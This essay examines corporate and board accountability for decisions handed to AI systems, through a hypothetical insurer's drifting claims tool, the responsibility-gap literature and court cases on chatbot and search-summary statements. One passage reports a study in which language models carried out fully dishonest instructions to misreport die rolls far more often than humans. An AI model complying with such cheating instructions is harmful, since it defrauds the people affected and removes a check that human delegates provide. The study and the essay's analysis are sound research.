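# Corporate accountability for decisions delegated to AI systems, and what documentation does and does not prove

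## The claim, and the terms it depends on

Corporate accountability for AI concerns who has to answer for a decision that a company has handed, wholly or in part, to an AI system. For example, an insurer might buy a tool that summarises claim files to help its claims handlers work faster. The risk team reviews the tool, a committee approves it, and a handler signs off every claim. A year later, the supplier has added a recommendation to pay or refuse at the top of each summary, and most handlers follow it without opening the file. The tool is now deciding claims, although the company still has a complete record of the review, the approval and the sign-offs.

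Eva Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI* (2026), a post of July 2026 on the Oxford Business Law Blog, argued that cases of this kind expose a gap in the way boards supervise AI. Erpenbach founded and directs an institute that bears her name and works on governance and accountability where people and AI systems share decisions. Her argument comes down to four premises:

1. Delegating a decision to an AI system does not discharge responsibility for that decision.
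2. Documenting the delegation, however neatly, does not discharge it either.
3. A clean process is evidence of diligence and cannot stand in for diligence.
4. If the system's role has changed and nobody has recognised the change, the people answerable for the decision may be answering for a system that no longer exists in the form they reviewed.

She concludes that a board must keep overseeing an AI system after approving it. She proposes "functional continuity review", her term for a periodic check that the system still does the job the board approved.

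These premises need different kinds of support. Whether responsibility survives delegation is a legal and ethical question that measuring AI systems won't settle. How much diligence a clean process proves is partly a factual question, because it depends on how often firms with good records also have good oversight. The premise about changed roles is conditional, so it supports the claim only if someone shows that roles do change unnoticed, and often enough to matter to a board.

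Erpenbach lists several ways the last of these could happen: a provider pushes out an update, the firm connects a new data source or switches vendor, or staff come to rely on the output. She gives three illustrations: decision support that becomes the decision because people defer to it, a summariser that staff start using to rank or screen documents, and a routine update that changes a system's behaviour without triggering a new review. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the ways in which accountability for AI fails, uses the term "temporal rationalization" for a similar concern, that AI systems change faster than the means of holding people to account. All of this is plausible, but Erpenbach's post is a three-minute read with no data, court case or named company, so each premise needs testing against evidence from elsewhere.

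One step in the argument already looks weaker than the rest. Erpenbach points out that central banks remain responsible for their decisions when their AI tools err, and says the same logic applies to corporate boards. But *AI and Central Banks* (Liu, Gullo and Bechara, 2024), by three lawyers at the International Monetary Fund, bases the conclusion about central banks on public law. Central banks are public agencies, which must give good reasons for what they do and act proportionately. A private company has no such general duty towards everyone it deals with. The paper also compares AI with outsourcing, where the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, already prescribes what a bank remains responsible for. That comparison applies more easily to private firms.

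Singapore's financial regulator has now taken the same position on private firms. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines under which banks and insurers remain accountable for the AI in their services even when a third party built it (*Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, The Straits Times, 2026). A regulator's expectation for one sector does not prove a general principle, but it shows that the first premise has support from a regulator as well as a blogger.

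### Companies and their boards

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, separately from the people who own it or work for it. Since it has no mind or hands, the law needs rules, called rules of attribution, for deciding which people's acts, statements and knowledge count as the company's.

Shareholders own the company's shares and, in most legal systems, elect its directors. The directors form the board, which has the legal power to manage the company or supervise those who do. In any sizeable firm, the board meets a limited number of times a year and leaves daily business to executives, such as the chief executive and the head of finance, some of whom may also be directors. Non-executive directors sit on the board but have no management role. Their job is to question and check the executives, on whom they depend for most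 of what they know about the company.

GUBERNA, the Belgian institute of directors, divides the work on AI between the executive committee and the board. The executive committee takes a position on the disruption AI may bring, and the board makes sure the company handles AI risk as part of its general risk management instead of leaving it to the IT department. GUBERNA also wants boards to ask what fallback exists if a system the business depends on turns out to be badly biased or drifts, meaning that its behaviour slowly changes.

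At the insurer, the claims handlers know what the summariser does day to day, and their manager probably does too, but a non-executive director knows only what somebody has put in the board papers.

### What an approval file contains

According to Erpenbach, companies that deploy AI now have rules on how staff may use it, a set process for approving each system, a list of the models in use, an audit trail, a risk team and a requirement that people oversee the results. For the insurer's summariser, the file might grow as follows. A use policy already limits what staff may do with AI, for instance by barring them from pasting customers' details into a public chatbot. Someone records the tool, its purpose, its supplier and the person in charge of it in a register (many firms call this an inventory). The risk team rates the tool, and the rating determines how much testing and supervision it needs.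 A committee or a senior manager then approves it for the purpose in the register. Once the tool is running, software logs who used it and what it produced. These logs, along with minutes and test reports, make up the audit trail. The file also names a form of human oversight, here the handler who signs off each claim.

Singapore's guidelines show in more detail what a regulator wants such a file to contain. The November 2025 draft, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, called for a register of each system's purpose and scope, model type, data, dependencies, life-cycle stage, risk rating and validation status, along with people's roles and links to the documents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) said in its statement on the draft that the risk assessment should cover impact, complexity and reliance. The final version, according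 to The Straits Times, calls for the register to include the approved modes of use and the humans accountable. The Business Times, in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026), listed the accompanying controls: data governance, testing, human oversight, cybersecurity, monitoring and change management. Firms have until October 2027 to set up the register and risk assessments and until October 2028 to set up the testing and monitoring, so there is no record yet of how well any of this works.

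Two items on those lists address Erpenbach's problem, at least in part. A firm that reassessed reliance every few months would have a fair chance of catching what happened at the insurer, and change management is meant to send an altered system back for review. However, both depend on somebody noticing the change, and change management begins only when someone reports it. A supplier's update may well prompt a report, but a slow shift in claims handlers' habits gives nobody an obvious moment to file one.

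### Accountability, responsibility and liability

A review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations found 113 distinct conceptions of the term, according to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026). A narrow definition serves best here, and the standard one comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the institutions of the European Union. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. For a company's board, the obvious forums are the shareholders, the regulator and the courts.

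Bovens insists on the word "may" because the possibility of consequences, whether or not any follow, separates holding someone to account from merely receiving information. He says transparency is not enough for a similar reason. A company could publish its whole AI register without any particular body scrutinising it.

This definition sharpens the premise about changed roles. Erpenbach writes that accountability can survive on paper while losing much of its content. The insurer's directors still have to explain the company's decisions, and the regulator can still question the board and punish the company. But the directors can no longer give a true explanation, because they would describe a tool that summarises. The customer whose claim the company refused therefore gets no account of why, although giving one is the first thing the definition requires. An objector may answer that nothing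 is missing, because the directors are accountable for their ignorance. That is right about the obligation, but it still leaves the customer without an explanation.

Nada Kakabadse and Andrew Kakabadse make a related distinction between accountability and "answerability" in *How to avoid an AI failure*, an article in the magazine Board Agenda. They use "accountability" for who signed the approval and who is liable, and "answerability" for whether someone in the boardroom can credibly explain why the decision was justified. They think most boards have accountability for their AI decisions and far fewer have answerability, but they cite no survey to support this. Under Bovens's definition, accountability includes the explanation, so a signature alone is not enough.

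Responsibility is the moral or organisational relation that makes a decision someone's to answer for. The OECD, in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of its principles for AI, also distinguishes the three words, and notes that "responsibility" can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. For companies that use AI, a causal link is not enough to establish who is responsible, because the insurer's software has one to every claim it helped to refuse. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) makes finer distinctions. Moral responsibility may depend on what a person knew and controlled, managerial accountability goes with a role, and organisational responsibility can attach to shared policies and practices. The authority to approve a decision is separate from all of these. A manager may have that authority while knowing little about the system,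 and another may have to answer for a process whose design they cannot change.

Liability is a legal consequence, such as damages or a penalty, that attaches to a company or a person. It can fall in a different place from accountability. Suppose the insurer's tool wrongly refuses several hundred valid claims. The director who chairs the risk committee had asked how the supplier tested the tool, had read the results and had arranged quarterly reports, none of which showed a problem. The company is liable, because it has to compensate its customers and pay a fine to the regulator. The director is accountable, because the regulator can call her in and the shareholders can question her and vote her off the board. She also shares responsibility with her colleagues, because they decided together to use the tool. But she owes no damages herself, because she took proper care.

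She would be at fairly low risk of liability in Delaware, the US state where many large American companies are incorporated. In an episode of their podcast *The AI Drop*, lawyers at the international law firm Freshfields called the standard for a director's liability there "pretty high" and compared the director at risk to an ostrich that refuses to look. But they also thought Delaware's courts had become more inclined over the last ten years or so to judge a board's oversight with hindsight. A ruling that no director owed anything would not refute Erpenbach's premises, because they concern who has to answer for a decision, not who has to pay.

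### Using a tool and delegating a decision

Delegation means giving someone or something else the power to perform a task or make a decision, with or without supervision. A handler who reads an AI system's summary, opens the file where the summary seems thin and then decides for herself is using a tool. If the system's output determines the result unless somebody steps in, the company has delegated the decision, even if its procedures manual calls it something else.

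According to an article on AIhub, what looks like a decision by an AI system always goes back to objectives, limits and permissions that people chose, and saying that the machine decided hides those people when someone should answer for the result. The warning is fair, and it fits well where an engineer has given software the power to delete files. "Always" is harder to defend in the insurer's case, where people chose to buy the tool and accept the update, but nobody chose to have it settle claims.

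Permissions offer one practical way to tell a tool from a delegate. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) contrasts a read-only system, for which light controls may be enough, with one that can change a simulation's settings and submit the run. The second needs controls that work before it acts and evidence that a reviewer can use later. Without them, liability mainly comes after the harm. Permissions are easy to check and are a sensible test for software that acts by itself. The insurer's summariser would count as harmless under this test because it only displays text, but its summaries became decisions when the handlers stopped checking them against the source material.

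Delegation also comes in degrees, and it was common in finance before the current generation of systems. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI. According to Financial Reporter's summary, *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 55% of the uses that firms reported involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. Firms described their own systems, so a firm in the insurer's position would have reported a summariser.

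The classification affects which controls a system needs. The Straits Times reported that under Singapore's final guidelines, basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, such as in proofreading e-mails or summarising internal meeting notes. AI for credit decisions or insurance underwriting calls for much stricter scrutiny. The same language model could do either kind of work, so staff can change the controls it needs by moving it from the first to the second, without changing its code.

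## Whether responsibility can pass to an AI system

If the insurer has in effect delegated its claims decisions to a summariser, some responsibility for those decisions may have gone with them. That can happen when people delegate to each other. A manager who hands a task to a competent colleague no longer has to answer for every detail, because the colleague now answers for some of it. Erpenbach's first premise denies that software can relieve anyone in this way. The usual argument for it runs as follows:

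1. To be responsible for a decision, one must be able to answer for the reasons behind it and bear the consequences.
2. Present AI systems can do neither, and the law does not recognise them as persons.
3. So responsibility for a decision does not pass to the AI system.
4. So it stays with whoever delegated the decision.

The last step does not follow from the others. If the AI system is not responsible, the people who delegated the decision may be, or nobody may be. Lightning that burns down a warehouse is not responsible for the fire, but that alone does not make the owner responsible. The argument needs a separate reason for holding the delegator responsible, and philosophers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether there is one.

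### Why an AI system cannot answer for a decision

When a language model explains why it recommended refusing a claim, someone at the insurer still has to check the explanation and take responsibility for it. The explanation can be fluent without matching the computation that produced the recommendation, and the model faces no consequences if the explanation is false.

A harder obstacle is that an AI system may be unable to suffer consequences for what it does. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argued that docking a robot weapon's wages, restraining it, damaging it or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter to us morally, so that we would feel we had done it a serious wrong if it turned out to be innocent. He doubted that machines would ever meet this condition. *Find the Gap* makes a similar point about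 blame. Indignation can change how people behave because they feel shame or remorse, but autonomous systems neither feel moral emotions nor respond to those of people. When developers retrain a system after complaints, they are the ones responding.

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* argues that anything that can reliably behave according to moral norms qualifies as morally responsible, so some robots could qualify. But it concedes that robots cannot do everything accountability requires, and that after a robot killed many people we would look for the humans behind it. These concessions matter more to a company than the main argument, because a customer whose claim was wrongly refused wants someone who can explain the refusal, reverse it and pay.

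The legal half of the premise is less controversial. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, law professor Petrin (2026) explains that a company's organs must generally be human officials or collective bodies such as the board. A company can be vicariously liable, meaning liable for what an agent did on its behalf, only if that agent is a human or a legal entity. The law can treat a computer program as an instrument through which somebody acts, in which case the program itself bears no responsibility.

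### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper starts from the widely accepted view that we can hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do, so an operator who follows the manual has control and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

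Matthias then described machines that learn. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay, we would blame nobody and share the cost. If the vehicle instead steers itself, using what it has learned about which terrain is easy to cross, and falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that caused the loss. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gained on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's average performance will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted that particular wait.

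Matthias thought the problem would grow with the technology. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct each mistake, but someone who trains a neural network has no list of what it has learned and can only test its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, so its designer has to allow errors. Matthias also doubted that human supervision would help. Some machines have more information than their supervisors or act too quickly for them, and if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the machine. He did not expect society to give these machines up, so he concluded that it must either blame people for what they could not control, which is unjust, or face a gap in responsibility.

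The argument is strong on who controlled a particular outcome, but people also control whether to sell or install a lift that learns. A dog's owner cannot predict which visitor it will bite, yet few people would excuse her for leaving the gate open. Matthias acknowledged in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He called this "a different point", but it is the main point for a company that buys a claims tool. His best examples also involve machines that keep learning while in use. A supplier that keeps a model fixed between releases can at least test the version its customers will get, although neither party can determine everything the model will do by inspecting it.

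Sparrow reached a similar conclusion by ruling out each party that might be held responsible. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It does so for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners, not because of a targeting error. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thought blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft did not control its choice of target, and the aircraft itself cannot suffer punishment. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be fully responsible themselves. He concluded that armies should not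 use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

Sparrow limited this argument to machines that choose their own targets in a strong sense, for reasons and ends of their own. He allowed that a weapon that merely goes astray sometimes might be close enough to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that the shell will land in the wrong place. The insurer's summariser is closer to the artillery, because although nobody can fully predict its recommendations, it has no ends of its own in claims handling. Software agents that pursue a goal over many steps are harder to classify.

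Sparrow's conclusion also makes it harder to use the gap as an excuse. If nobody could answer for what a system does, he would advise keeping it away from decisions for which somebody must answer. A company that used it anyway would have to answer for that choice.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. Singapore's call for firms to name accountable people in their registers is similar, and would give customers and regulators someone to question. It also reduces Sparrow's worry about fairness if the person named is senior and free to refuse, but not if a middle manager is listed without her agreement.

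### Payment and punishment

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher separated the question of who should compensate a robot's victims from the question of who deserves punishment. Compensation is the easier question. A legislature can impose strict liability, which does not require the victim to prove fault, or make one party liable for what another does. It can also set up an insurance fund.

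Punishment is harder to arrange, because the person punished has to deserve it. Danaher argued that people who suffer harm look for a culprit, and that robots will cause more harm as their use grows. But robots will lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers will often not have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent, and any remaining blame will be spread thinly across a large team. Danaher concluded that people will want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. He relied on experiments by Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people match punishments to the seriousness of the wrong and the wrongdoer's blameworthiness, even when they say they care more about deterrence.

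Danaher recognised that someone who believes in retribution may see no gap here, because if nobody deserves punishment, no guilty person has escaped it. His concern is that people will still want someone punished when nobody deserves it, and may find a scapegoat or lose trust in the law. At the insurer, the obvious scapegoat is the handler whose name is on every refusal, a position some researchers call a "moral crumple zone". *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions whether the desire for retribution deserves this much weight.

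He also considered making senior managers answer for robots as commanders answer for troops. This would give the public someone to punish and might make companies more careful. But he warned against making the standard too strict, citing the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed after the Second World War for crimes by troops with whom he had reportedly lost contact. For corporate accountability, the retribution gap seems the least serious gap, because a board can owe customers an explanation and their money even if no director deserves to go to prison.

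### A harm that no employee foresaw

Suppose the insurer's supplier lets the tool adjust its recommendations based on which refusals customers later challenge. People who write their claims in a second language challenge fewer refusals, so the tool gradually recommends refusing more of their claims, and several hundred people lose money the insurer owed them. Nobody at the supplier or the insurer foresaw this, and every employee did their job with ordinary care.

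On Matthias's account, the employees lack the control that responsibility requires. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denied that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes one way this process might work, in which demanding reasons from others helps to locate responsibility. At the insurer, a customer would demand an explanation and the claims manager would have to look for one. She would probably ask the supplier the same question, and neither company could then claim to be unaware of it.

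This is a good account of what should happen after the first complaint, but it is less convincing about the earlier refusals. The manager may truthfully reply that she had no idea, which gives the customer an answer but still nobody to blame. Flexible practices can give people new duties from now on, but they can't change what those people knew at the time.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, deals with this problem better because it distinguishes four gaps instead of treating responsibility as a single thing that is either present or missing. A culpability gap exists when no human can fairly be blamed for a harm, and they thought this was the gap Matthias had really described. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain to others what they did with the help of an AI system. A public accountability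 gap exists when citizens cannot get such an explanation from public institutions. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to carry it out.

There may well be a culpability gap among the insurer's employees. There is also a moral accountability gap as long as nobody can tell customers why the insurer refused their claims, but the insurer could close it by examining its data. The public gap applies less directly to a private firm, although the regulator will want much the same explanation. The active gap should worry the insurer most, because if it had assigned someone to compare refusals across groups of customers, that person would probably have found the pattern. The four gaps therefore need different remedies, and a company that cannot find a guilty employee still has work to do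 on the others.

The remaining reply is that the responsible party may be the company as a whole rather than any one employee. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with aims and judgements that its members may not individually share. They thought an agent was fit to be held responsible if it faced a morally significant choice, could understand and get evidence about the options, and had enough control to choose between them. A company can meet these conditions even when no employee does. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compared companies and AI systems as non-human agents that act in the human world.

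The insurer meets all of the conditions. It faced a morally significant choice about how to decide claims. It held the customers' letters, the refusals and the later challenges, so it could have discovered the pattern. It could have corrected the tool or stopped using it. The claims manager may never have seen the challenge data, and the analyst who had it may have had no power over the tool. But the company had both the information and the power, and it could have foreseen the harm even if no employee did.

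A company may organise its checks well and still be unable to find a problem. Petrin thinks such gaps in responsibility are possible but probably rare, because harm usually traces back to a failure in an area such as design, testing, deployment or supervision. He identifies two that may remain. In one, everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable. In the other, an offence requires knowledge or intent that no human or company had. Group agency doesn't remove either gap. An organisation that has taken every reasonable care is no more to blame than an individual who has done the same.

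Even then, the insurer has to answer to these customers. It promised to pay valid claims, and a mistake by its tool does not cancel the promise. It can still investigate, reopen the files and pay, whether or not it was at fault. This gives the fourth step a reason that the original argument lacked. Responsibility stays with the company because it already had a duty to these people and still has the means to fulfil it. The tool's inability to take on that duty matters because it leaves the company with nobody else to pass it to. The reason is weaker for a stranger to whom the company had promised nothing, who would need to point to some other duty, such as a duty to take care.

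A company and its managers can be responsible for different failures in the same case, so holding the company responsible need not allow the people inside it to escape blame. But the worry that it will has some basis in experience. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people called for punishing individual bankers and chief executives as well as fining their companies.

### What legal personhood for AI would change

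If the difficulty is that an AI system is not a legal person, a legislature could try to make it one. List tentatively argued that some AI systems, like companies, might eventually qualify as responsible agents with limited rights and legal personhood. Until then, he wanted regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had built them to act as moral agents or if some arrangement transferred liability to another party.

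A more modest proposal than personhood is to treat an AI system as a legal agent. This would make it easier to hold companies liable, because the system's acts could count as the company's own, or as those of something like an employee. Petrin considers both proposals theoretical and sees no sign that courts or legislatures are moving towards treating AI systems as agents. Even if they did, a claimant would have to show that the system's conduct met the legal test for a wrong and fell within the tasks the company had given it. Outside the two narrow gaps he identifies, Petrin thinks existing law is largely sufficient for now.

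Full personhood, by contrast, could move liability away from the company. If the summariser could own property and defend a lawsuit, customers with refused claims might have to sue it instead. They would gain nothing unless it had assets or insurance, which would have to come from the insurer using it or from the supplier. A legislature could require a minimum fund, but it can already require a company to buy insurance without creating a new kind of legal person. Companies might also give their most dangerous decisions to systems with little money.

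When a company apologises or explains itself, people do the explaining, and they can change how the company works. Even if an AI system were a legal person with its own bank account, it would still depend on its owner to explain what happened and to make changes. The law could therefore change who pays without changing who ought to explain. Delegating to the system would also still be the company's choice, just as hiring a poorly funded contractor is.

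### Why people may blame the delegator less

The argument so far concerns where responsibility belongs. Experiments suggest that when someone delegates a harmful decision, other people often shift the blame to whoever received it.

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher used an experiment with money to test whether people can avoid blame by delegating a decision. In each group of four, one participant could choose between a fair division, which gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair one, which gave 9 points each to that participant and one other person and 1 point each to the remaining two. The participant could make the choice or delegate it to the other person who stood to gain. Afterwards, the people who stood to lose had a chance to pay to punish the others. Most of the punishment for an unfair division fell on whoever had chosen it, whether that was the first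 participant or the delegate. Delegating was therefore an effective way to avoid blame, even though the person who delegated still gained from the result.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. A human delegate is a reasonable target for blame, because the delegate could have chosen the fair division, but a machine is not. Some of the blame that left the decision-makers in this experiment therefore did not go to anyone who could bear it.

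Companies also appear to attract less blame when an algorithm makes the decision. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, using online samples, a sample chosen to resemble the wider population and a group of technology workers. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers attributed the difference to people being less inclined to think an algorithm was motivated by prejudice.

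That reaction is partly right. A recruiter who rejects women because he dislikes them commits a wrong that software cannot, because software has no dislikes, and it makes sense to feel less indignant when he is absent. But the applicants have still lost their chance of a job, and in many legal systems a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its effects, whatever the motive. The missing motive is therefore not enough to conclude that the company is less liable. People were also judging descriptions of hiring scenarios, so their reactions are only indirect evidence of what a court would decide.

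Delegating to an AI system can also make the person who delegates less honest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues reported thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. When they reported it themselves, about 95% were honest. When they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report, about 75% were. When they only had to set the machine's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

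Honesty fell most when participants could get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to. They still chose a goal that favoured profit, and they kept the money. It would be odd to hold them less responsible because their instruction was vague, since the vagueness made cheating comfortable. A sales director who tells an AI system to "maximise conversions" and asks no further questions is in much the same position, although a die-roll game for small sums cannot show how often real managers behave like this.

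The same studies also compared human agents with language models. Participants did not always request more dishonesty from machines than from people, but the machines carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models have since replaced the ones studied and may refuse more often. Still, a company that replaces a human delegate with software loses someone who may object to an order. An employee's ability to refuse an order is a large part of why we can hold her responsible for obeying it.

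Whether a fall in blame shows that responsibility has moved depends partly on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that disagreements about the responsibility gap often reflect an older dispute about which comes first, being responsible or the practice of holding people responsible. If being responsible comes first, the experiments show how people assign blame but not whether they assign it correctly. If the practice comes first, a lasting change in how people react might eventually change what responsibility is.

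Even on that second view, people can make mistakes by the standards of their own practice, and some of the evidence seems to show such mistakes. Kim and Hinds (2006), whose work Danaher describes, found that people blamed a delivery robot less if it explained what it was doing. Hinds and colleagues (2004) found that people held robots less responsible the less human the robots looked. Neither the explanation nor the robot's appearance changes who chose to use it or who could have prevented the harm. If such things can shift blame, a shift in blame is poor evidence that responsibility has shifted too.

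The error may still help the company. Customers who feel less outraged by an algorithm's refusal may be less likely to ask for an explanation, so the insurer's directors shouldn't take a small number of complaints as evidence that the tool is deciding claims well. The tool learned to refuse the customers writing in a second language because of a lack of complaints.

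## Whether the company still answers for what its system did

Courts would decide most lawsuits by the insurer's customers quickly, because the insurer promised to pay valid claims. A customer who sues on her policy has to show only that the policy covered her loss and that the insurer did not pay. Cases are harder when the person suing has no contract with the insurer, such as a driver whom the tool wrongly describes as a known fraudster.

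### How an act becomes the company's

Courts developed the rules of attribution for companies that act through people. Petrin traces the main English rule to a 1915 House of Lords decision. Under this rule, a company itself commits a wrong if the wrongdoer is senior enough to count as its "directing mind". If the wrongdoer is more junior, the company may be vicariously liable. In Canada and the UK, a stranger's claim against a company therefore has to begin with an individual's wrong, unless the law imposes strict liability. Some US courts are more flexible and combine what several employees did or knew.

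Someone harmed by a company's AI system has five main routes to the company:

| Route | What the claimant must show | Is "the AI did it" an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own statement | The words count as the company's and were false or otherwise unlawful; for damages, often carelessness too | No |
| Agency | Someone with authority to act for the company did the act | No, because the law treats software as the company's instrument |
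| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | Sometimes, if no employee did anything wrong |
| Strict liability | The product or activity caused the harm; for a product, usually a defect as well | No |
| Fault | The company owed a duty of care, breached it and caused foreseeable harm | Not by itself, but the harm may have been unforeseeable |

In the cases Petrin reviews, the courts looked at how the organisation had designed and controlled the AI system, how it had managed the risks and what it had delegated. They did not ask whether the system itself had acted wrongly.

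### False statements by chatbots and search engines

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot suggested he could claim the lower fare after travelling, but linked to a page that contradicted this, according to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*. Air Canada refused the refund. It admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, Business Law Today reported.

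Moffatt took his case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims and whose decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from an agent, servant or representative, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" and called the argument "a remarkable submission", as quoted by the Canadian law firm Lerners. The phrase "a separate legal entity" was the tribunal's paraphrase, though later accounts often attribute it to Air Canada. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded Moffatt damages of $650.88, roughly the difference between the two fares, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*.

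In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This is narrower than the rule many people cite the case for, that a company is liable for whatever its chatbot says. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false or misleading information, and that he relied on that information and lost money. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected known errors would have a better defence. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of the law on automated tools, which seems right.

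Such defences can succeed in the US. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court rejected a defamation claim over ChatGPT's output without holding a trial. Petrin concludes that courts have not held developers liable merely for releasing a system that can make mistakes, and that courts give weight to warnings and efforts to reduce errors.

The Munich Regional Court I, a German court of first instance, required less of the claimants when it gave judgment against Google on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear alongside its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It also connected the publisher with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages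 made that connection, and the source listed first did not mention the publisher.

The court decided that the overview was Google's own statement, because Google had introduced the AI, only Google could influence its algorithms, and the overview made claims that none of its sources had made. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it should be liable only once someone had told it about an obvious violation. It also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly, but a reader's ability to check a false statement does not excuse whoever made it. The court added that if Google were not responsible, there would be a gap in the publisher's protection, because the publisher could not sue the linked websites for something they had never said.

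The publisher did not have to prove fault, but it was seeking an interim injunction, which orders a party to stop. German law generally requires intent or negligence before it awards damages for such a wrong, so the judgment does not make Google pay for every error in an overview. The judgment may also be overturned. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

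Other German courts have not all agreed. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as evidence that the courts are converging on direct liability. But on 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin Regional Court II refused to treat AI search summaries as the search operator's own commercial communication. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026), the court thought users understood that the summaries came from other websites. The Berlin claims involved trade marks and unfair competition, while the Munich case was about a company's reputation, which may explain some of the difference. The Hamm ruling was also about unfair competition, however, and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

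The Berlin argument would be of little use to the insurer. A search engine's operator can at least argue that it helps people find what others have written. If the insurer tells a repair garage that a driver is a known fraudster, the garage will take that as the insurer's own statement.

### Agents and suppliers

An "AI agent" is software that carries out a task over several steps. Despite the name, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats it as an instrument of its user. The US law firm Dickinson Wright argues in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that this makes it harder for companies to escape liability. An employer may avoid liability for an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of his own, meaning he does something unconnected with the job, but a company cannot make that argument about a tool.

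Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a contract made by software (an "electronic agent") can also bind a company, even if no person reviewed it. If the insurer's software accepts a settlement, the insurer probably has to pay it.

In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should go further and treat AI agents as legal agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he says, a company could replace its writers, lawyers or doctors with cheaper software and also escape liability for mistakes. His point about incentives is good, but full legal agency might also give companies the "frolic" defence that they lack now, a problem that treating software as a tool avoids.

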